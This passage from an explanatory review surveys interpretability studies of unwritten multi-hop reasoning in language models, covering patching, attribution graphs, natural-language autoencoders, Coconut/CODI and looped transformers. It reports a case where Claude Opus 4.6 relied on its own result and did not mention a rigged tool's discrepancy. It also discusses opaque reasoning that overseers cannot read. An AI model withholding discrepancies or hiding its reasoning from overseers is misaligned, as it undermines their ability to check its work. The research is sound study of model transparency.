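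For the first hop, they measured the log probability that the lens gives to the start of Stevie Wonder's name at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then changed the song (e.g. to "Thriller") or the relation (e.g. to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model identifies the singer, the original wording should give the higher log probability, which would happen half the time by chance.

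For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state x in the direction that raises this score fastest, to x + α∇EntRec(x), where EntRec is the score and α a small number. They then checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured closeness by the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over both directions. This test only required the model to give similar answers to both prompts, even if the answers were wrong.

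The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test, at the layer where the share was highest:

| Model | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second. The evidence for the second hop is also weaker than the percentages suggest, because the test counts it as a success whenever the predictions moved closer, even by a negligible amount.

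With the song changed, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests in the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance. If the two successes were independent, we would expect about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45%. This comparison is rough because the peaks come from different layers, but it suggests that the model was not much more likely to use Stevie Wonder on prompts where it recalled him more strongly.

The results behind these averages varied widely by type of question. In 12 of the 52 types, more than 64% of prompts passed both tests in the largest model. (The paper's summary gives this figure as more than 80%, but that was the threshold for each hop on its own.) Questions about the national anthem of the country led by a certain president scored well in all three models, while some other types showed almost no evidence of two hops.

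### Moving a state with activation patching

The logit lens only reads a state. Activation patching changes one, as in the earlier example of replacing Athens with Rome. In its basic form, it has three steps:

1. Run the model on one prompt and record the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
2. Run the model on another prompt and overwrite the state at a chosen token and layer with the recorded one.
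3. Let the remaining layers run, and see how the output changes.

We could record the model's whole hidden state at "Oakland" in a question about the state containing Oakland, and use it to replace the hidden state at "Dallas". Even if the model then answers "Sacramento", this patch alone doesn't show that the model used the bridge entity, because the patched hidden state contained information about Oakland as well as California.

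In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used several kinds of patching to find where each hop happens. They started with 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six open models, they dropped any question the model could answer without the song or the first relation. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own.

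The researchers read each state with a method called Patchscopes. It gives the model a list of names with short descriptions, ending in a placeholder "x", and replaces the state at "x" with the one being read. The model then continues the list by describing whatever that state seems to encode. States from the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" produced the bridge entity for 41% to 78% of the questions, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right. States from the last token produced the final answer for 71% to 86% of the questions answered correctly.

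Patchscopes can overstate how often a hidden state encodes the entity, for two reasons. First, Biran and colleagues tried every layer as a destination for the patch, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a single mention of the entity as a success. Second, the patched state passes through further layers of the model, which could derive John Lennon from a state that encodes only the song, much as a powerful probe can compute an answer that the state doesn't contain. Biran and colleagues argue that if the model can extract the entity in this setting, it can probably also do so while answering the question.

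The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for the bridge entity at the end of the first hop and for the answer at the last token:

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, when answer right | Bridge entity, when answer wrong | Answer, when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
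| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity appeared before the answer in every model, as the two-lookup account predicts. In four models, it appeared later on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right, most clearly in LLaMA 3 8B. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier on questions the model got wrong, so a late first hop can't explain every failure.

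The middle of the process is less clear. If attention copies John Lennon to the last token and the model then looks up his wife, John Lennon should become readable there at an earlier layer than Yoko Ono. In three of the six models, the final answer became readable first on average. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't rule out the expected order, but some answers may have reached the last token by another route. The researchers ran two tests for information moving from the end of the first hop to the last token. One blocked attention between those positions, and the other looked for John Lennon at the last token. At least one test detected relevant information moving in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions.

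### Sending a late state back to an early layer

If a model fails because it finds the bridge entity too late, it might succeed with more layers. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They recorded the state at a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the recorded state into an earlier layer at the same token. In the ten-layer example, the state that contains Texas after layer 7 could be put into layer 4, so that layer 6 can use it to retrieve the capital. Back-patching adds no outside information, because the state comes from the model's own first run on the same prompt.

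Patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token patched. In all four LLaMA models, patching the last token worked better than patching the end of the first hop. This suggests that those models failed more often in the later stages than in finding the bridge entity.

These figures count a failure as repaired if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs and the 80-layer model more than 3,000, and choosing one that works requires knowing the answer. Some repairs could come from disturbing the state at all, and patching in unrelated states of similar size would show how often that happens. The result is good evidence that many failures can be repaired using what the model has already computed, and weaker evidence that they happened because the model computed it too late. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching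 as a practical method, and they expect written reasoning to work far better.

### How many hops models manage without writing

Two-hop questions often allow shortcuts, even when they look hard. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "the United States" just because she is American. The shortcut test for language models mentioned at the start checks whether a model can answer correctly from only part of the prompt. It would detect this guess, but not a memorised link between the whole question and its answer.

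Invented facts give tighter control, because no training text can connect them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts and then asked two-hop questions about them. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other real. They can't have memorised the combination in the mixed case, so success there is strong evidence that a model can make two hops internally. The failures show that knowing two facts isn't enough, and that how the model learned them also matters.

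Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, went back to real facts but combined them in unlikely ways. One question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon, and each template has enough possible answers that guessing would be right less than 5% of the time. The models had to answer immediately.

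In some tests, Greenblatt added filler after the question, namely the numbers from 1 to 300. The accuracy was:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 reached 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, so these figures may understate what the newest models can do.

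Each filler token gives the model another hidden state but no extra layers. A result that appears in layer 7 at one token can reach only the later layers of the tokens that follow. If running out of layers were the only problem, filler shouldn't help this much, so the models may also need more room to search for facts in parallel.

In another test, Greenblatt separated recalling facts from connecting them. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with the facts needed for each hop, so that it only had to match entries. With the problem and tables repeated in the prompt, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It also answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly from memory. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in using one recalled fact to recall the next within a single pass.

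The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain, because users can't switch off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt started the answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning might still have been hidden, but he put the chance that this greatly inflated the results at slightly under 10%. The near-chance scores on four hops support his estimate, since hidden written reasoning should have made them much higher.

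### An attribution graph for Dallas

Accuracy figures can't show which route a model took on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs to trace it. The graph's basic units are features. Each feature is active on only a few kinds of text and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The procedure is as follows:

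1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP modules, which transform the information at each token, by adding up the contributions of features. A penalty keeps most features inactive at any one time.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and keep its attention weights and rescaling factors fixed. Substitute the features for the MLP modules, and add an error term wherever their output differs from the original. On this prompt, the substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model.
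3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one. With attention and rescaling fixed, the contributions add up. If the Texas feature has an activity of 2 and its link to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 1.2.
4. Remove the features and links that have little influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of features and other nodes to about a tenth and the explained behaviour by 20%.
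5. Look at the texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group related features by hand.

The substitute matches the model's output on one prompt, but it may compute that output differently. The error terms have no interpretation, and a large one means part of the computation is missing from the graph. Because the procedure takes the attention weights as given, the graph can show that Texas influenced the last token, but not why attention moved it there from "Dallas".

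In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using 30 million features. For the Dallas question, the Dallas features activated Texas features, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promoted "Austin". The graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

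The researchers tested the graph by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital.

The researchers then ran the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap isolates the bridge entity better than patching the whole hidden state would, because it adds California without adding Oakland, and the prompt still contains "Dallas".

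### What the swap proves

The swap shows that the Texas features can determine the answer to this prompt. The model must also have a way to get from a state to its capital that works for more than one state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce Sacramento.

It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas. Suppose one model gives Austin a score of 3 through Texas and 1 through the direct link, while another gives it 1 through Texas and 3 through the direct link. Replacing Texas with an equally strong California has different effects:

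| | Sacramento | Austin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly through Texas | 3 | 1 | Sacramento |
| Mostly through the direct link | 1 | 3 | Austin |
| Mostly through the direct link, California four times as strong | 4 | 3 | Sacramento |

A strong enough intervention can therefore make a minor route look like the main one. This is a practical concern because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which goes further than removing them. They also needed a stronger intervention when they replaced Texas with a place that wasn't a US state. To estimate how much each route contributes, researchers would have to vary the strength of the swap and test the effect of removing the direct link.

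We also can't infer from one successful swap how the model answers other two-hop questions. Dallas is a well-known city, and the differences between question types in LLaMA-2 suggest that results for questions about state capitals may not carry over to questions about singers' mothers. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs and acknowledge that the sample is biased. By their rough estimate, attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the other three quarters, we don't know whether the model used a similar mechanism that the method missed or a different one. A fair estimate would need to use a set of questions chosen in advance and count every failed graph and swap.

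According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

### Translating hidden states into text

Attribution graphs take expertise to read, and the features limit what they can express. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train a language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

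1. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description z.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to calculate the original state from it.
3. Training reduces the squared distance between h and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns this by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser has to choose words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction.

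If Texas makes up a noticeable part of the state at "is", a description that leaves it out should produce a worse reconstruction. But this objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries of the text leading up to each state, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far during later training. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

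The descriptions can reveal intermediate results that a model doesn't write down. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account, because features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem.

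Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to intervene on the model. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its state at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's state. The model then often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

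The descriptions also contain many false claims. The researchers checked claims about the text the model had read, and found that those about broad themes were more reliable than those about names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the model's unwritten reasoning are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

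On two-hop questions, the verbaliser may make a hop that the original model hasn't yet made, because it is itself a language model. If it receives an internal state that encodes Dallas and a request for the US state containing Dallas, it may write "Texas" in its description through its own reasoning.

An edited description could provide a better test. Researchers could change "Texas" to "California", use the reconstructor to calculate the resulting difference, add it to the state, and see whether the model answers "Sacramento". The edited description would have to omit the word "Sacramento", since the added vector might otherwise promote that answer directly. The mouse experiment had this weakness, because the edited text contained both of the new rhymes, but another experiment did not. A prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model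 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without specifying which number to choose, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

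## Reasoning steps that are vectors in Coconut and CODI

When a language model writes "Texas" on its way to answering "Austin", people can read the word, and researchers can change it to see whether the answer changes. Coconut and CODI keep this intermediate step but use a vector instead of a word. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, and they call a hidden state used this way a continuous thought. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop but a different training method. Researchers can often decode the numbers in a calculation from these vectors, but on one of Coconut's main test tasks, deleting all the vectors leaves its accuracy almost unchanged.

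### Feeding the last state back in

In the earlier example, the hidden state (3, 1) scores 3 for Texas and 1 for California. In ordinary text generation, the model writes "Texas" and starts its next pass through the layers from the vector for that word, (1, 0), which has no California component. Coconut starts the next pass from (3, 1) without choosing a word.

With three continuous thoughts, the full sequence is:

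question, opening marker, h₁, h₂, h₃, closing marker, answer

Here h₁ is the last hidden state at the opening marker, h₂ is the last hidden state at the position of h₁, and so on. The researchers fix the number of thoughts in advance. After the closing marker, the model writes words again. CODI also passes each state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back.

A continuous thought passes through all the layers again, as a written word would, so a bridge entity that the model finds too late in one pass is available from the start of the next. Because the model doesn't have to pick a word at each step, the whole loop is differentiable. But the intermediate steps aren't readable, which increases the model's opaque serial depth.

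### Two ways to train the vectors

Training the loop on questions and answers alone does not help. Hao and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. It solved 14.4% of them, while a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately solved 16.5%. Coconut and CODI therefore both learn from written reasoning.

Coconut replaces the written steps in stages. Take this problem: Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, so how long do 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take? With two vectors for each written step, the stages are:

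| Stage | Between question and answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | 2 vectors, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | 4 vectors, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | 6 vectors |

At each stage, the loss covers only the remaining text and the answer, so the first two vectors don't have to reproduce "10 × 3 = 30". But the remaining text at stage 1 includes "30 + 40 = 70", which is easier to predict if one of the vectors contains 30. With this training, Coconut solved 34.1% of the problems.

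CODI trains one model on two tasks at the same time. In the teacher task, the model learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. In the student task, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. An extra loss term compares the hidden states from the two tasks at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". If a layer's hidden state there is (0.8, −0.2) for the teacher and (0.5, 0.1) for the student, each coordinate differs by 0.3, and this term moves the student's state towards the teacher's. The teacher's state reflects the written steps, so the student has to get the same information from its continuous thoughts.

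Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. When they kept that step, CODI's accuracy with GPT-2 fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Without the comparison at the colon, it fell to 24.5%.

CODI's 43.7% is close to the 44.1% that GPT-2 achieved with written reasoning, and CODI took about a third of the time. The gap was larger with Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model with a billion parameters, which scored 55.6% with CODI and 61.6% with written reasoning.

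### Several alternatives in one vector

Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. Here is a small example with invented words:

- Rex is a wug.
- Rex is a dax.
- Every wug is a blick.
- Every dax is a fep.
- Every fep is a zorp.

Is Rex a zorp or a toma? A model that writes its steps has to choose between wug and dax first, and wug leads to a dead end at blick. A model with continuous thoughts could go through these states instead:

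1. 0.5 wug + 0.5 dax
2. 0.5 blick + 0.5 fep
3. 0.5 zorp

It reaches zorp without choosing between the two paths. Extending every path one step at a time is breadth-first search, and the arithmetic is the same as in Neural-LP's matrix multiplications. The blending that makes a memory network's state hard to read would be an advantage here.

Hao and colleagues built a dataset called ProsQA from puzzles of this kind, with up to six steps. To see what the vectors contained, they stopped the loop early and had the model continue in words. In one puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories. After one continuous thought, the most probable next category was "lempus", at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87. "Rorpus" follows from "grimpus", another of Alex's four categories, and not from "lempus", so the first thought had evidently not restricted the model to "lempus".

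This is weak evidence for a parallel search, though. Every language model spreads its probability over several words before it picks one. A model that had solved most of the puzzle while processing the question could also become more confident with each step, without using the vectors to search.

Coconut solved 97.0% of the ProsQA puzzles, and the same model with written reasoning solved 77.5%. But Hao and colleagues also trained a version in the same stages with fixed pause markers in place of the continuous thoughts. This version has no loop, and it solved 96.6%. A version trained in stages with neither vectors nor markers still solved 95.5%. The loop mattered more on GSM8K, where the version with markers solved 24.1%, ten points fewer than Coconut.

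### Four studies from 2026

Four later studies examined what the vectors in Coconut and CODI do:

- Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, used Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the vectors with written steps from GSM8K, then removed, edited and swapped them.
- Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, ProsQA and a simpler logic task. They stopped the loop early, searched the vectors for the expected steps, and changed the questions to check what they had decoded.
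- Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, used GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3-4B. They erased one vector at a time on GSM8K and on questions about common knowledge.
- Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, used GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K and ProsQA. They compared Coconut and CODI with versions that lack the loop or use a different training schedule.

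### Whether the model needs the vectors

Aswal and colleagues removed all the vectors from trained models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after:

| Version | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause markers, no loop | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
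| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |

On ProsQA, Coconut and CODI did just as well without their vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same when they inserted the closing marker early. On both logic tasks, the models rarely needed any vectors to reach their final answer, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. Coconut therefore doesn't need to search through the vectors to get its high score, although the vectors might still carry out a search when they are present, or the model might search while it reads the question.

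As Coconut's thoughts progress, more probability goes to categories on the correct path. Aswal and colleagues conclude that this pattern isn't specific to the loop either. They also found it in the version with pause markers, and when they kept the loop but mixed the training stages, the pattern in GPT-2 reversed.

Removing the vectors cut Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.7% to 7.7%, but this drop probably overstates what they contribute. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a GPT-2 to answer immediately, and it solved 16.8% of the problems, more than twice as many as Coconut without its vectors. Pause markers provide stronger evidence, because a Llama trained with them fell to 3.9% when they were removed, while an ordinary Llama with no special training solved 7.7%. Removing something the model always had in training seems to disrupt it, regardless of what was removed.

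For a fairer comparison, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer immediately, with written steps and with vectors. On GSM8K, using vectors instead of answering immediately changed Coconut's accuracy by less than one point. It raised CODI's accuracy by 5.9 points with GPT-2 and lowered it by 2.4 with Llama. Written steps were more accurate than vectors in all four models, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. So a model trained to rely on vectors needs them for arithmetic, but similar training can produce a model that does almost as well without them.

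Training may also explain the odd result in the last row of the table, where GPT-2 did better without its vectors. This version's training mixed the stages, so it included written steps throughout. Without the vectors, the model may have gone back to writing out its steps, as its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained only with written steps.

The vectors mattered much less in the larger models. Chang, Bai and colleagues found that removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of the answers. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of answers that change, so these models lost at most 10.7 points, while Coconut with GPT-2 lost 28. The gap therefore can't be explained only by the fact that one study counted changed answers and the other counted correct ones. Model size is the most likely explanation, since Li and colleagues also found that stronger models changed their answers less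 often. But the teams trained their models separately, and small differences in training clearly matter here.

### Recovering the written steps

Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's vectors with the logit lens and looked at the five highest-scoring words for each. Among the problems that CODI solved, the decoded numbers matched the expected intermediate results in 97.1% of those with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. The vectors that held these numbers usually alternated with others that had no obvious meaning.

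CODI gains more from its training than the intermediate results alone. Shen and colleagues trained another GPT-2 to write out only those results, and it reached 34.0% accuracy, almost ten points below CODI.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe set a stricter test, in which the decoded words have to contain a complete solution. Their program looks at the ten highest-scoring words for each vector. It works backwards through a known solution from the final answer, checking that each number appears before the result it leads to. In the problem about Carmen, the top-ranked numbers in Coconut's vectors were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

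For Coconut with GPT-2, the program found the reference solution in 54% of the correctly answered problems. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions also counted, and to 93% when the program could take numbers directly from the question. For Coconut with Llama and both versions of CODI, the program succeeded in 65% to 71% of the correctly answered problems when it could take numbers from the question, but in only 8% to 17% when every number had to come from the vectors. These three models mostly stored the results of calculations rather than the numbers that went into them.

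With ten words per vector, a solution could appear by chance, so the researchers also searched for solutions to unrelated problems. Even with five attempts per problem, they found one only 2% to 8% of the time. When a model's answer was wrong, they still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time, so finding a correct solution in the vectors doesn't guarantee that the model used it.

Chang, Bai and colleagues used a linear map instead. They had a model write out its reasoning and recorded its hidden state at the end of each step. They averaged the vectors that roughly corresponded to that step and trained a single matrix to convert the average into the recorded state. The matrix raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. A matrix can do little reasoning of its own, so this result is more convincing than one from a powerful probe. But both sets of states come from the same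 question, so some of the match could reflect the question rather than the step. Training a matrix on the hidden state at the end of the question would show how much.

Results from Aswal and colleagues show that Chang, Bai and colleagues go too far in calling the vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning. On GSM8K, Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 with pause markers produced the expected intermediate results more often than CODI did, although it solved far fewer problems (26.4% against 41.8%). So readable numbers can appear without the loop and without good performance. They also found that the position of a vector is a poor guide to the step it contains, especially late in the sequence. This doesn't contradict Dilgren and Wiegreffe, whose search only requires the numbers to come in a possible order.

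### Checking a decoded step by changing the question

A decoded number can have more than one source. In Carmen's problem, 40 could come from 5 × 8, or from adding the 10 in the question to the earlier result, 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tell such possibilities apart by changing the question:

1. Take the highest-scoring number in a vector, here 40, and list the calculations that could produce it.
2. Pick one of them, such as 5 × 8, and change a number it uses. With 9 sudokus instead of 8, it predicts 45, while 10 + 30 still predicts 40.
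3. Run the model on the new question and decode the same vector. If it now gives 45, the change supports 5 × 8.
4. Repeat with other changes, three in all for each calculation, and link the confirmed steps into a solution.

This method doesn't need a reference solution, so it can also reveal unexpected reasoning. It was tested on 460 problems in which every number is different and fits into one token. For Coconut with GPT-2, the method confirmed a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers when at least one of the three changes per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. For wrong answers, the share was up to 62 percentage points lower. A missing solution could therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong.

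The method worked less well for Coconut with Llama, where the share of confirmed solutions was up to 49 points lower than with GPT-2. For CODI, the choice of model made little difference. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that models trained without written solutions may be harder to read.

They also describe their evidence as correlational. Changing the number of sudokus changes everything the model computes from the question, so the vector may switch from 40 to 45 even if the model reaches its answer by another route. To test whether the model uses the 40, researchers would have to keep the question the same, change only the vector from 40 to 45, and see whether the answer changes from 70 to 75.

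### Changing the vectors themselves

Li and colleagues set one of the six vectors to zero, let the model compute the remaining ones, and checked whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, depending on the vector. On the questions about common knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10%. Zeroing the middle vectors often changed the most answers. A vector of zeros is an unusual input, though, so some answers may have changed because of the disruption rather than the missing information.

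They also measured how erasing one vector affected the answer they could read from each later vector. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next. In Coconut and CODI, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early vector to the last. So even if the decoded numbers form a sequence, information may not pass through the vectors in that order.

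Li and colleagues also tested whether a model considers both answers at once, using yes-or-no questions that it answered differently on different runs. Their score is the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so a split of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.4, while 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.05. When they used the model's normal answer format, the score was low from the first vector on. When they put the vectors into a separate prompt designed for reading them, the score was much higher and dropped only at the last vector. The way researchers read the vectors therefore affects whether the model seems to keep both answers open.

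Studies disagree most sharply about what happens when a model receives vectors from a different problem. When Chang, Bai and colleagues swapped in the whole sequence of vectors, only 2.5% of the answers changed, compared with 95% when they swapped written reasoning. But Aswal and colleagues did a very similar experiment with activation patching, on GSM8K with GPT-2, and found that inserting another problem's states at all the vector positions moved the output strongly towards that problem's answer in both Coconut and CODI.

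Different models probably account for much of this disagreement. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the test with Llama, the inserted states had almost no effect in Coconut but a strong one in CODI. Chang, Bai and colleagues used larger models and report one set of figures for both systems combined. Both teams used arithmetic problems, so the task doesn't explain the disagreement. On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues found no effect from the vectors, which fits the results of removing them.

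Chang, Bai and colleagues interpret their results more favourably. They describe the early vectors as critical, but keeping the first vector and removing the rest still changed 8.7% of the answers, compared with 10.7% for removing all six. The first vector accounts for about a fifth of the effect, only slightly more than an equal share. Their best evidence that the vectors matter is a small edit to an early vector, which changed 24.1% of the answers. But they chose the direction of the edit to make the correct answer more likely. Like the swap of Texas for California, the edit shows that a vector can influence the answer, but not how much it normally does.

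Aswal and colleagues found a similar gap on ProsQA. Removing the directions the output was most sensitive to did not lower accuracy, but making them much stronger changed some of Coconut's answers. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree and that decoded patterns should not count as explanations unless they are tested with comparison models and interventions.

### Discrete codes in place of free vectors

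A continuous thought can be any vector, including a blend that matches no word. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, restrict the choice to a list of 10,000 codes. They build and use the list as follows:

1. Turn written reasoning into an image of the text, and use a text-recognition network to compress the image into a short series of vectors.
2. Replace each vector with the nearest one on the list. If the list contained only (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, (0.8, 0.3) would become (1, 0). Training adjusts the list so that a decoder can reconstruct the text from the codes.
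3. Add the codes to a language model's vocabulary, and train it to produce codes and then the answer, just as it would produce words.
4. Improve the model by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for a correct answer, and another if a separate model can solve the problem with the help of the decoded text.

The codes remove one difficulty of continuous thoughts, because the model has to pick one code at a time instead of passing on a mixture. But unlike a word, a code has no fixed translation, so readers still depend on the decoder.

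With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 63.3% of the GSM8K problems using 6.5 codes on average. It solved 81.2% with written reasoning but needed about 127 tokens. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 54.0% with codes and 69.4% with written reasoning.

The codes' advantage over continuous thoughts is less certain. Chang, Liu and colleagues list 16.1% for Coconut and 7.1% for CODI with the same 4-billion-parameter model, using results from earlier papers. Both scores are below the model's 26.2% when it answered immediately. Yet Chang, Bai and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, report 58.9% for CODI with a smaller Llama model. The low scores may therefore reflect poor training more than a weakness of continuous thoughts.

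The decoder's text is easy to read but sometimes misstates the problem. Given a question about Eliza's wages, the decoder wrote about Ethan and "extra comic pays". Given a problem in which James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, it gave the distances in miles and called 180 the distance of one sprint, when it is the total for one day. The arithmetic and final answers were right in both cases, and Chang, Liu and colleagues consider the errors inconsequential.

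The errors matter for anyone who wants to know how the model reasoned. The decoder receives the codes but not the question, so if the codes don't contain Eliza's name, it has to make one up. It could fill in a missing step of the calculation in the same way, and readers could not tell which parts of the text came from the codes. The reward for helpful decoded text doesn't solve this, because text can help a second model find the answer without describing how the first one did. The codes do make a direct test easier, since researchers could swap one code for another from the list and see whether the decoded step and the answer change together.

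## Recurrent depth and the dispute over OpenAI's Astra

Coconut and CODI feed a vector back into the model where a written word would otherwise go. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a word, starting each run from the hidden state produced by the previous one. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model Astra this way, and safety researchers objected. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the model's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. How reassuring that is depends on what depth measures and on which steps people can read.

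### Running the same layers again

In the ten-layer example from earlier, the model retrieved Texas in layer 7, too late for layer 6 to look up the capital. Back-patching repaired many failures on two-hop questions by copying a late state into an earlier layer. A looped transformer does something similar for every token. If layers 4 to 7 form the loop, the first run can find Texas in layer 7 and the second can find Austin in layer 6, so the model can make both hops before it outputs anything.

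Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built an open model of this kind, with 3.5 billion parameters, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has three parts:

1. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors e.
2. A block R of four layers updates a state s, which starts as random noise: s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}).
3. Two closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

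With r loops, the computation passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. That is 8 layers for one loop and 132 for 32 loops, although the model stores weights for only 8. The number of loops varied at random during training, so users can choose it when they run the model.

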